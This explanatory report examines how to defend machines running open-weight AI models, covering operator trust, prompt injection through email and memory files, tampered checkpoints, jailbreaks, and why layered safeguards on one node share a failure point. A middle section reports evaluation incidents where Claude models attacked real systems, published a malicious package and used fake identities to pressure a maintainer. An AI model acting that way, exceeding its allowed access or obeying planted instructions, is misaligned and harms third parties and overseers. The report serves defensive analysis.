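# Defending trusted and untrusted machines that run open-weight AI models

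## Nodes, operators and open weights

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Most people use AI as a service, where the company that built the model runs it on its own computers and sends back answers. Open-weight models can also run elsewhere. Starting from the same file, a hospital can run the model in its own server room, a stranger can run it on a graphics card and sell the answers, and a criminal can run it on somebody else's computer.

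Defending machines that run open-weight models, and defending other people from them, depends heavily on who runs the machines. Some protections work only if a cooperative operator installs them and leaves them on. Others must work against a machine even when the defender knows nothing about it, including its model's instructions.

### Weights, and what it takes to run them

A model's weights are the numbers set during training. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes them as the parameters that define a model's behaviour by adjusting how it prioritises different parts of its input. Anyone with the weights file and enough hardware can run the model. They can also change its answers if they are able to fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on new examples.

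Open-weight models are often not open-source, because developers publish the weights but keep back the training data and much of the code. Outsiders can use and modify such a model but cannot rebuild it from scratch. Licences restrain users less than one might expect. Özcan and colleagues point to the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence expressly prohibited.

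Running a model (inference) means loading its weights into the memory of one or more graphics processors (GPUs), feeding in text and producing the reply piece by piece. The largest models need a lot of memory. One example is GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026. It builds on an earlier model, GLM-5, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. Hugging Face's *GLM-5* lists that earlier model at 744 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active for any one piece of text. If GLM-5.2 is the same size, its weights take up about 744 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. Nvidia's Rubin accelerator has 288 gigabytes of memory, so three of them would hold the weights and leave only about 120 gigabytes for inference itself.

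Smaller models need much less hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-27B, one of a class of models that people can often run locally, scores 20 on a general ability index from the firm Artificial Analysis. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47. However, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models which fit on consumer GPUs match frontier performance within a year or less. A hijacked office PC may well run a model as good as last year's best, though it will not run the strongest open model.

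A model on its own only produces text. An agent is a model that ordinary software runs in a loop. The software gives the model a goal and a list of tools. The model writes a request to use a tool, the software carries out the request and returns the result, and the loop continues until the task ends. Many agents also keep memory files, which they write in one session and read in the next, and some exchange messages with other agents.

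The loop can turn incoming text into action. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, measures the resulting danger in a simulated office where an agent handles email, calendar entries and documents. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI planted an attacker's instructions in that material and checked whether the agent followed them. A node is a machine that runs a model and exchanges messages, files or results with others, or an agent running on such a machine.

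### What a host can do, and what the download removes

When Anthropic found people using its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development, it banned and reported the accounts and used the findings to strengthen its safeguards. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* attributes this partly to Claude running on a closed system that Anthropic oversees. On that system, Anthropic could see the activity and ban the accounts.

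*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), goes through the options a developer gives up by publishing weights and concludes that they "are lost permanently". The table adds rate limits, which any host can impose.

| Control | On a hosted model | Once someone has downloaded the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Classifiers screen requests and answers | Only if the operator chooses to run a filter |
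| Rate limits | The host caps requests per account | The operator's hardware is the only cap |
| Logging | The host can watch for patterns of misuse | Any logs belong to the operator |
| Suspension | The host closes the account | There is no account to close |
| Repair | The host fixes a weak safeguard for all users | Existing copies stay as they were |
| Withdrawal | The host switches the model off | Copies go on running and spreading |
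| Trained refusals | Part of the model | Travel with each copy until someone removes them |

Open weights remove the developer's control over how a model is used. A hospital's IT department can still filter and log what the model does on its own machine, and sometimes a defender is better off without the developer's rules. After OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models, CBS News reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models for part of its investigation. Guardrails on the closed models had blocked its reverse engineering as a suspected attack.

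A developer can restrict who uses a model before release, but these restrictions end once it uploads the weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August Z.ai gave only selected security partners access to its next model, GLM-5.3, in controlled environments. By mid-October, Epoch AI was ranking GLM-5.3 as the top open-weight model for cyber work.

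### Four parties and three machines

Four parties have a part in what an open-weight model does. The developer trains it and decides whether to publish it. The distributor stores the files and offers them for download. For most models this is Hugging Face, which according to Özcan and colleagues hosted more than 200,000 text-generating models in July 2025. A distributor can take down a model's page but has no control over copies people already have. The operator has administrative control of a node and can change its weights, prompts, tools and logs. The fourth party is the people and machines the node deals with, such as patients, customers, websites and other agents, who usually see only what the node sends them.

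CAISI's test of GLM-5.2 involved the first three roles. Z.ai was the developer, Hugging Face was the distributor, and CAISI became an operator when it put the weights on its own cloud servers. The roles can overlap, since Z.ai also sells hosted access to the model.

An operator can check that the model file it received is the one it expected. The delivery company DoorDash, for example, told a congressional inquiry that it validates model files with cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that change if anyone alters the file (Uren, 2026, *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*). This check doesn't show DoorDash's customers what the company did with the file afterwards.

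This report uses three nodes as examples throughout. The first is a hypothetical hospital's own server, which runs a downloaded model as an agent that summarises patient notes, drafts letters and reads the appointments inbox. Two of the benefits AISI lists for open weights would appeal to the hospital: no data goes back to the model's provider, and the provider cannot change or retire the model once it is in use. The hospital's administrators have every reason to cooperate with whoever is defending the system, but the agent still reads email from anyone who writes to it.

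The second node is a GPU on which a stranger sells inference. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* notes that any company with servers can offer these models to customers, and names Amazon and Microsoft alongside specialists such as Together AI and Fireworks. The seller can also be one person with a rented GPU. The buyer cannot tell from the reply alone which version of the model produced it or what hidden instructions came with the request. CAISI did not use Z.ai's service or third-party hosts for its tests, and warned that results from them might differ, especially on security and safeguards. A host can change a model without malicious intent, for example by quietly compressing it to save money.

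The third node is a hijacked computer running an altered copy of the model. Its legal owner may suspect nothing. The operator here is the intruder, who has removed the model's refusals and written its instructions. Attackers already use open agents. According to Axios, researchers at the security company Dream found them in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

Nobody has a count of any of these machines. Uren cites figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, which show that 60 percent of American token requests (tokens are the units of text that models process) went to open-weight models in August 2026. OpenRouter's billing records don't include models run on private hardware, so neither the hospital nor the hijacker would appear in them.

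### How capable the open models are

In July 2026, CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. It rated the model's general ability on par with that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its hacking ability on par with that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026. CAISI compares models using a method from educational testing, which gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The chance that a model solves a task is σ(θ − δ), where the function σ turns any number into a probability. CAISI fitted the general ability scale to results from 35 models on 15 benchmarks.

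An overall score like this hides how much results vary by task. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 95.5. On PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting a whole program in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Open models look closest to the frontier on exam questions and fall further behind on long tasks, which are what an attacker wants an agent to do.

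GLM-5.2's safeguards had mixed results. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI wrapped them in publicly known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), but it never refused on ten tasks that asked it, as an agent, to develop a working exploit. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. None of 31 public hijacking attacks worked on it in the simulated office. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quotes a consultant who reports talk on Russian-language forums about how easy the model is to jailbreak for hacking. Forum talk is weaker evidence than a controlled test, but CAISI tested only one list of public jailbreaks.

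CAISI's assessment cautions that safeguards for open-weight models "can be circumvented when self-hosted", however well they resist clever prompts. CAISI tested only an unaltered copy of GLM-5.2, with its trained refusals in place. The refusal figures therefore describe the model a hospital would download, and defenders cannot use them to predict what a model on the hijacked computer would refuse to do.

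Newer models are better at cyberattacks. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a test of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, on a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. A full attack on the network has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one run out of ten, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The simulation has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result applies to small, badly protected networks.

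In October, Epoch AI published a more practical demonstration. Its researchers used GLM-5.3 to build working exploits for six Firefox releases from security fixes that were already public but had not yet shipped to users. Each exploit cost roughly $1,000.

### How far they trail

Most estimates of the lag measure the time between the release of an open model and the release of the first closed model to reach the same score. Raschka (2026) did this on 3 December in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using an index built for comparisons over time. Epoch AI found an average gap of 8 points on its own index of general ability, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Signal and Syntax's *NIST says DeepSeek V4 Pro trails the frontier by about eight months* (2026) reports an earlier figure from CAISI.

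| Estimate | Ability | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro (best overall) | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo (best American) | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | about 6 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Average of the leaders since January | 4 months |
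| CAISI, May 2026, via Signal and Syntax | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 months |

The spread has several causes. One is that the lag grows between releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November and 93 days behind a month later. The choice of test matters more. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private benchmarks and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though it notes that poor hosting of the open models may inflate the private figure. The gap may also be widening. Tom's Hardware reports that tighter chip controls and measures against distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, could push Chinese models to nine months behind.

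Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* raises a different objection, that American labs very likely hold far better models than they have released, so comparing release dates understates their lead over Chinese labs. This is a good point about who is ahead, but it matters less to a defender, who wants to know how long after a capability first appears in public behind a host's filters it will be available without them. AISI calls this interval preparation time and finds that in cyber it has shrunk from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months. A hospital would be wise to plan for four months.

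### Layers and assumptions

The usual answer to unreliable safeguards is defence in depth, which means using several protections so that if one fails, others can still stop the attack. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes layers of protection in training, filters on the deployed product and monitoring after release, backed by society's general resilience. One company can supply the first three for a hosted model, but when a model is downloaded, the filters on the node and the monitoring of its use are up to the node's operator.

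A threat model specifies what a defender is protecting, who might attack it, what the attacker can do, and what the defender assumes. The hospital might want to protect its patient records from an outsider who can send email to the agent, and assume that its administrators are honest and the server runs the software they installed. Nobody could justify those two assumptions for the stranger's GPU, and both are false for the hijacked computer.

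## What it means to trust a node

When a hospital's IT department calls its server trusted, it could mean that hospital staff control the machine, that the machine runs the model, prompts and tools the staff installed, or that the model does what the staff want. A machine can meet one of these conditions and fail the others.

### Control, configuration and behaviour

Control concerns who operates the machine and whether they cooperate with the defender. Configuration concerns whether the machine, including its weights, prompts, tools and network connections, matches its description. Behaviour concerns what the model does with its inputs.

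The literature has no standard definition of a trusted node. As a working definition, a trusted node is one whose operator cooperates with the defender and whose configuration the defender can set or check. An untrusted node is one about whose weights, instructions, goals and operator the defender assumes nothing. Calling a node untrusted is not an accusation. Many people who sell time on a GPU may be honest, but the hospital has no way of telling which. The label also depends on who is defending. The hospital's server is trusted for its own IT department and untrusted for a clinic across town that receives letters from it. (Research on AI oversight also calls some models "trusted", but there the word means that researchers are confident the model is not working against them.)

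Some nodes fall between trusted and untrusted. A partner hospital might refuse to let outsiders inspect its server but cooperate in every other way. A defender can reasonably expect the hospital to report a break-in, but should not assume anything about which weights the server runs.

Configuration is the easiest of the three to define precisely. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, survey security research on AI models that companies sell as online services, and they define a property called service integrity. Let M be the model the customer paid for and S whatever actually answers. For every request x that the customer might send, service integrity requires

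D(S(x), M(x)) ≤ ε

Here S(x) and M(x) are probability distributions over complete replies, since a model can answer the same request in different ways. D measures how far apart the two distributions are, and ε allows for harmless differences from hardware and from processing requests in batches. The bill must also match the published price for the tokens the service actually used.

A customer cannot see either kind of breach in individual replies, and breaches may be common. Zhou and colleagues cite a mid-2024 audit of nine companies that hosted Meta's open-weight Llama models. In that audit, 11 of 31 endpoints (addresses that accept requests) gave replies whose distribution differed from the one Meta's own weights produce.

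The working definition leaves out behaviour because nobody can check it the way they check a file. Comparing two hashes gives a yes or a no, but a test of behaviour covers only the inputs the testers tried. Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, argue that trustworthiness is not a fixed property of a model. They split it into five dimensions: safety, robustness, transparency, accountability, and privacy and security. They also borrow the idea of an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work, from vehicle safety standards. A system should detect when it has left those conditions and fall back to something safe. That is difficult for an agent that reads email from the public, because any stranger can send it something its testers never thought of.

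### Tampered files and absorbed instructions

Five hard cases show how far the working definition goes. No combination of answers on control and configuration fixes the answer on behaviour.

| Case | Does the operator cooperate? | Is the configuration as described? | Does the model do what its operator wants? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest operator, tampered checkpoint | Yes | Yes, if the tampering came before publication | No |
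| Honest operator, agent has absorbed hostile instructions | Yes | Yes | No |
| Honest operator, mistaken about its own controls | Yes | No, but the operator thinks so | Depends on the model |
| Dishonest operator, unaltered model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Node has changed hands unnoticed | No longer | Possibly | Yes, for the new operator |

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights. If the hospital downloads a checkpoint that somebody has tampered with, loading it may compromise the machine itself. Zhou and colleagues cite a scan of Hugging Face that found 91 malicious models and nine malicious dataset scripts, all of which ran hidden code when a user loaded them. Loading such a file can give an outsider partial control of the node, which is then no longer trusted even though its administrators are honest.

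Other tampering changes only the weights, for example by training the model to misbehave when its input contains a certain phrase. If somebody swapped the file after publication, its hash will not match and the hospital can catch the change. If the tampering happened before publication, the hash will match, and the node will meet the definition of a trusted node while running a model that will misbehave. Operators have other ways to look for tampering, but none of the 50 defences that Zhou and colleagues evaluate targets supply-chain attackers.

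An agent can also pick up hostile instructions after a clean installation. The hospital's agent might open an email containing instructions addressed to it, follow them, and copy them into its memory file. The staff would still be cooperating, and the weights, prompts and tools would be unchanged. Zhou and colleagues attribute this weakness to how models read. The operator's instructions, the user's request and outside documents should carry different levels of authority, but current models receive them all as one sequence of tokens, with nothing to enforce the difference. The hospital could treat the memory file as part of the configuration and check it for changes, but this would offer limited protection because the agent must be able to change its memory for it to be useful.

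### Anthropic's evaluation incidents

An honest operator can also be wrong about its own machine. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026, Anthropic began checking its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 runs, a Claude model had broken into real systems, at three organisations in all. The models were closed and ran without the filters and monitoring that Anthropic puts on its public products.

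The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor that supplied the test environments, had left the connection open without either company knowing.

Each incident went differently:

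- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it.
- An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

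By the working definition, these machines looked trusted because their operators were honest and could have inspected every network setting. But the ability to inspect a setting doesn't guarantee that anyone has done so. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* acknowledges that Anthropic had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces all the later public disclosures to the same underlying issue in a single evaluation scenario, but Anthropic describes a different fictional scenario for each of its July incidents.

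Anthropic was then wrong a second time, because its July search had missed a set of transcripts in which the model also turned out to have internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

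In July, Anthropic had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because the models kept describing the internet as a simulation in their written reasoning. In its September assessment, it concluded instead that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased towards carrying on. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence separately, the copies judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment in its reasoning for about 1 percent of its actions.

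Anthropic also replayed the run from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to the malicious package, and added evidence that the target was real. The share of replays in which the model's reasoning acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45 percent. The model stopped using its original route only when an added line said outright that the host was on the public internet, and in 22 percent of those replays it still looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

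These experiments are imperfect evidence because other AI models graded most of the results and an edited transcript doesn't fully reproduce the original situation. Irregular's account is also more favorable to the models. CyberScoop quotes the company as saying that they mainly "believed they were in simulated environments". Still, the replays are better evidence than the models' own explanations, which were all that Anthropic had relied on in July.

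A separate incident supports this. In *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Kumari reports that during a July test by AISI, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake identities to press the maintainer into approving it. The attack failed. When Anthropic replayed the run from one point, Mythos 5 started the attack in 83 percent of replays, while three other models did so in 0 to 13 percent under similar conditions. The outcome therefore depended on the model, even with the same operator and much the same setup.

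The hospital can't use any of these percentages to predict how GLM-5.2 would behave. The configuration mistake is more relevant to the hospital, since it could misconfigure a firewall whatever model it runs. Anthropic believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents.

### Dishonest operators and stolen control

A dishonest operator can breach users' confidentiality without altering the model. The stranger selling inference could run an exact copy of GLM-5.2, meet the service integrity condition on every request, and still keep every patient note the hospital sends. For this reason, Zhou and colleagues treat the confidentiality of users' data as a separate security goal. Attestation, cryptographic evidence of what software a remote machine is running, can support a claim about the model, but it does not ensure that the seller is honest about anything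 the evidence leaves out.

A well-behaved model can make a dishonest operator more dangerous if good behaviour means doing what the operator wants. A reliable, obedient model would help the intruder on the hijacked computer. He might not need to remove its refusals, since the unaltered GLM-5.2 never refused CAISI's exploit tasks.

Control can also pass to somebody else without anyone noticing. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that attackers stole one of its API keys in March. An API key is a password that lets a program use a hosted model, and the attackers used it to spend a substantial amount of METR's credit. In May, attackers tried and failed to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by accident. METR believes that no sensitive information leaked in either incident.

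The thieves in March got hold of METR's credit but did not take over a node. It would be worse if someone stole the password of the hospital server's administrator, because the server would still have the same name, address and software. Any earlier conclusion about who controls it would be out of date from the moment of the theft.

### What a guarantee rests on

Each guarantee about a node depends on some component working as expected, which Zhou and colleagues call the trust anchor. In Anthropic's tests, the guarantee that nothing could get out depended on a network setting. When a chip attests to its software, the guarantee depends on the chip and its manufacturer. The anchor determines which attackers a defence can stop. For example, a guarantee that depends on the seller's own software cannot protect a customer from the seller.

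It also determines who can deploy the defence. Zhou and colleagues rated 50 published defences on whether a client (a customer who sends requests to a hosted model) could deploy them without the provider's help. The table groups their ratings by type of defence.

| Type of defence | What the guarantee mainly rests on | Defences | Client can deploy alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware isolation | The processor and its maker | 2 | 0 |
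| Cryptographic inference | The mathematics of the protocol | 8 | 0 |
| Verifiable serving | Proofs or statistical tests of the service | 4 | 1 |
| Runtime isolation | The provider's serving software | 2 | 0 |
| Differential privacy | Random noise that hides individual records | 5 | 2 |
| Prompt sanitisation | The client's own machine | 5 | 5 |
| Model hardening | The trained weights | 8 | 1 |
| Input and output checks | Filters around the model, often other models | 8 | 7 |
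| Architectural isolation | Ordinary software that limits what an agent can do | 4 | 4 |
| Watermarks and fingerprints | Marks in the model or its output | 4 | 0 |

Clients can deploy 20 of the 50 defences alone. The other 30, which include every cryptographic and hardware mechanism, need the provider's cooperation. Twenty of the 50 address distrust of the provider itself, and clients can deploy only six of these alone. Five of the six remove or disguise sensitive words before a prompt leaves the client's machine. The sixth is a statistical test that compares a service's replies with those of a reference copy of the model.

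These counts describe the studies that Zhou and colleagues selected, and deployability was among the ratings their two coders agreed on least. The survey also leaves out protections that work by modifying open weights. The broad pattern is still believable, because only the party running a machine can turn on its hardware protections.

Open weights change which defences the hospital can deploy. On its own server, the hospital is both provider and client, so it can install defences from either column. When it buys inference from the stranger, it can deploy only the 20 available to a client. Unlike customers of closed models, however, it can download the weights and use its own copy as the reference for the statistical test. The hospital is not a client of the hijacked computer, and any guarantee has to rest on something outside that machine.

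### Zero trust

Security engineers faced a similar problem before language models. Company networks traditionally put their defences at the edge and gave broad access to anyone who got inside. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) compares this to an airport, where passengers go through one checkpoint and everyone in the boarding area then counts as safe. The paper calls such an area an implicit trust zone. An attacker who gets into one can move from machine to machine with little to stop them.

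Their guidance, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published, recommends that "trust is never granted implicitly but must be continually evaluated". An organisation following it assumes that an attacker is already on its network. It puts a checkpoint in front of each resource, as close to the resource as it can. One component decides whether to allow a request, and another opens, watches and closes the connection. NIST sets out seven tenets:

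1. Treat every data source and computing service as a resource to protect.
2. Secure all communication, whatever network it comes from.
3. Grant access one session at a time, with the fewest privileges the task needs.
4. Base each decision on the identity of the requester, the state of its device and its recent behaviour.
5. Monitor the security of every machine, and trust none of them inherently.
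6. Check identity and permission before granting access, and keep checking during use.
7. Collect information about machines, traffic and requests, and use it to improve the rules.

At the hospital, running in the server room would not by itself give the agent any access. To write a letter to a patient, it would request that patient's record. The checkpoint would confirm the agent's identity and the state of its server, then open that one record for that one session. A request for the next patient's record would go through the same checks.

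This works well for a node that changes hands, because yesterday's decision does not carry over to today. It helps less against an agent that has absorbed hostile instructions, which still has the right identity and runs the right software. A sudden request for 500 records might look unusual enough to block. A request for one record that the agent often uses would probably go through, and the narrow permissions would then limit the loss to that record.

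Rose and colleagues note that an organisation using zero trust cannot impose its internal policies on external actors such as the general public. The hospital can refuse a connection from the stranger's GPU, but it cannot make the seller install monitoring. Zero trust also relies on trust anchors, here the checkpoint and the hospital's identity system, and an attacker who controls them can approve his own requests.

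### Recording trust by property and time

A threat model is more useful when it records each property of the hospital's server separately, with the evidence for it and the events that would make that evidence out of date. Just listing the server as "trusted" leaves out most of what a defender needs to know, because the server might have honest administrators but an open internet connection, or the right weights but a poisoned memory file.

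| Property of the hospital's server | Possible evidence | What would make it out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Only hospital staff administer it | Access logs and a review of accounts | A stolen password |
| The weights match the published file | A hash check | Any later change to the stored file |
| The agent cannot reach the open internet | Attempts to connect from the agent's own machine | A change to the network |
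| Patient notes stay inside the hospital | Records of outgoing traffic | A new tool or connection |
| The agent follows only staff instructions | Tests, which cover only the inputs tried | The next email it reads |

The date each property was last tested matters as much as the property itself. The earliest of Anthropic's incidents took place in January, but the company did not learn until late July that its test environments had internet access. A dated entry for the network connection would at least have shown when someone last tested it, or that nobody had.

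The hospital could fill in very little for the stranger's GPU. A statistical test might support an entry for the weights on the day of the test, but nothing the hospital can run would show where its patient notes go afterwards. The hospital could fill in nothing for the hijacked computer, so none of the hospital's protections should depend on that machine.

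## Why defences on one node share a point of failure

Suppose the hospital installs five protections on its server. A system prompt, which the software puts before every request, tells the agent to ignore commands in emails. A filter screens incoming messages, and the model is trained to refuse openly harmful requests. A monitor watches the model's internal activity, and a log records what the agent does. Because one administrator account can change all five, they provide less defence in depth than they appear to.

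### The argument in four premises

1. Whoever administers a node running open weights can change its weights, prompts, filters and logs.
2. A defence running on that node therefore lasts only while the administrator allows it.
3. Some nodes will have hostile or unknown administrators.
4. So anyone who wants to limit harm from those nodes must do it from outside.

The first premise follows from what an operator is. The serious objection is that developers might be able to train a safeguard into the weights that even the administrator couldn't remove without ruining the model. It takes experiments to find out how long trained safeguards last. But even a permanent one wouldn't protect the prompt, filter or log, and the administrator could still load a different model.

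Attestation can make the second premise false. The hospital could refuse to send patient notes to the stranger's GPU until the machine's hardware supplies evidence that it is running a particular protection. The seller could still switch the protection off, but would lose the hospital's business. This works only on a seller who wants something from the hospital. It doesn't stop the intruder on the hijacked computer, who can send phishing emails without supplying any such evidence.

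The third premise is hard to dispute when anyone can download the weights. A hospital can reasonably dispute it for its own server because it knows the administrators, but a stolen password would make the premise true there too.

The fourth premise depends on outside measures being possible, but an outsider can act only when something leaves the node. If the operator asks for dangerous instructions and reads them on his own screen, a firewall has nothing to block. The argument implies that protection against unknown nodes has to come from outside them, but not that enough protection is available there.

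### What a hostile administrator does to the arithmetic

The usual argument for layered defences is that, if the layers fail independently, the chance that they all miss an attack is the product of their individual chances of missing it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out this rule and notes that it needs correcting when failures are not independent. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how large the correction can be with an example of ten safety techniques that each fail 10 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail together once in 10 billion cases. If the failures always coincide, the figure is 10 percent, the same as for one technique alone.

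The hospital falls between these extremes. Suppose each of its five layers fails in 20 percent of attacks. If the failures are independent, all five fail together in 0.2⁵ of attacks, or 0.032 percent. Now let *h* be the probability that whoever controls the administrator account is hostile, and suppose that a hostile administrator switches everything off. With *n* layers on the node, the probability of total failure is

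P = h + (1 − h) × 0.2ⁿ

P cannot fall below *h*, however many layers the hospital adds to the server. A layer outside the server that also fails 20 percent of the time multiplies the whole expression, including *h*, by 0.2.

| Protection | Chance that the administrator is hostile | Total failure |
|---|---|---|
| Five layers on the node | 0% | 0.032% |
| Five layers on the node | 5% | 5.03% |
| Six layers on the node | 5% | 5.01% |
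| Five layers on the node, one outside | 5% | 1.01% |

These illustrative figures assume that the five layers fail independently while the administrator is honest, that a hostile administrator disables all five, and that the outside layer fails equally often whoever runs the node. The last assumption is the most optimistic, because a hostile administrator can use the whole machine to look for a way past the outside layer. If that layer failed half the time against a hostile administrator, total failure would be about 2.5 percent, still half the hospital's rate with six layers on the server.

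*h* matters more than any of this, and nobody has measured it. For the hijacked computer it is 100 percent, so the five layers there stop no attacks, and a single outside layer lets through 20 percent of them.

An administrator who turns off the hospital's protections because they slow down the letters has the same effect on the sum as a malicious one, for as long as the protections stay off. Dung and Mai include unwillingness to accept the drawbacks of safety among the failure modes that different techniques may share.

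### Common-cause failure

Reliability engineers call this problem common-cause failure, where one event or condition disables several parts that the designers had counted as separate. *Technical Note*, an article in the journal *Nuclear Safety* on defining the term, reports that such failures have occurred in virtually all complex systems that use redundancy, and that the term has no standard definition.

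The Fukushima nuclear accident is a well-known case of one event defeating several defences. According to NEI Magazine, the plant's engineered systems held up remarkably well, even in conditions far beyond those they were built for. But its defence in depth relied on measures such as the single-failure criterion, which requires a safety system to keep working after any one component fails. Planning for one failure at a time was inadequate against the tsunami, which was an overwhelming common cause of failures.

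The beta factor is a standard measure of this problem. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) describes it as the probability that, when one channel fails, a common cause disables the others too. In the hospital example, each layer on the node fails because of a hostile administrator in 5 percent of attacks and on its own in another 19 percent, for a total of 24 percent. The beta factor is therefore 5/24, or about 21 percent.

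A shared off switch can be hard to see in tests. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) gives the exact probability that two layers both fail:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the layers' individual failure rates and ρ is the correlation between their failures. For any two layers on the hospital's server, ρ is only 0.17. Multiplying the five 24 percent failure rates together predicts total failure in 0.08 percent of attacks, but the true figure is 63 times higher. With five layers, a correlation that looks mild between pairs can account for most of the total failures.

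Layers can also share weaknesses when nobody has tampered with them. Yang tested several kinds of gate, which approve or stop an agent's proposed actions, on 560 actions that they should have stopped. Two AI judges each missed 10.5 percent of these actions, and 5.2 percent got past both. If the judges' errors had been independent, only 1.1 percent would have. Combining one of the judges with 174 fixed text-matching rules worked much better. The rules alone missed 13.4 percent, but only 1.3 percent got past both the rules and the judge, close to the 1.4 percent expected if their errors were independent.

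Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers, n = ln P / ln g, where P is the joint miss rate and g is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates. Under the stricter of two ways of counting misses, any two judges equalled 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and the rules plus one judge equalled 1.9 to 2.1. Using judges from different vendors brought no clear advantage. This fits an experiment by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, described in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026). They had coding agents based on 23 models write 48 versions of one program and found substantial shared failures.

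So the hospital should mix different kinds of layer, and it shouldn't count two AI filters as two full layers. However, the rules in Yang's study missed 53 percent of the bad actions in a subject area they were not written for, even though no attacker was adapting to them. The study also tested gates only while they were running. A better mix of layers on the server reduces the second term of the hospital's sum, (1 − h) × 0.2ⁿ, but does not change *h*.

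### Who can switch this off?

A simple test for shared control is whether the same person can switch off two defences. If so, the defences may still catch different mistakes, but they count as only one defence against that person.

| Defence | Who can switch it off? | Does it survive a hostile node administrator? |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The node's administrator, by editing the text | No |
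| Activation monitor, which reads the model's internal values as it works | The node's administrator, by stopping the program | No |
| Log kept on the node | The node's administrator, by deleting or rewriting it | No |
| Log sent to another machine | The node's administrator for new entries, the other machine's administrator for old ones | In part |
| Firewall on the machine | The node's administrator | No |
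| Firewall on the network | The network's administrator | Yes, if all the node's traffic passes through it |

It matters where the log is kept. Smith (2012) recounts that the computer scientists who published a list of security principles in 1975 doubted the value of recording attacks, because an attacker who could alter data might also alter the record. Sending each entry to another machine partly solves this problem. Once an intruder takes over, he can stop the log or fill it with false entries, but he cannot erase the record of how he got in. If somebody notices that the entries have stopped, the hospital has a warning.

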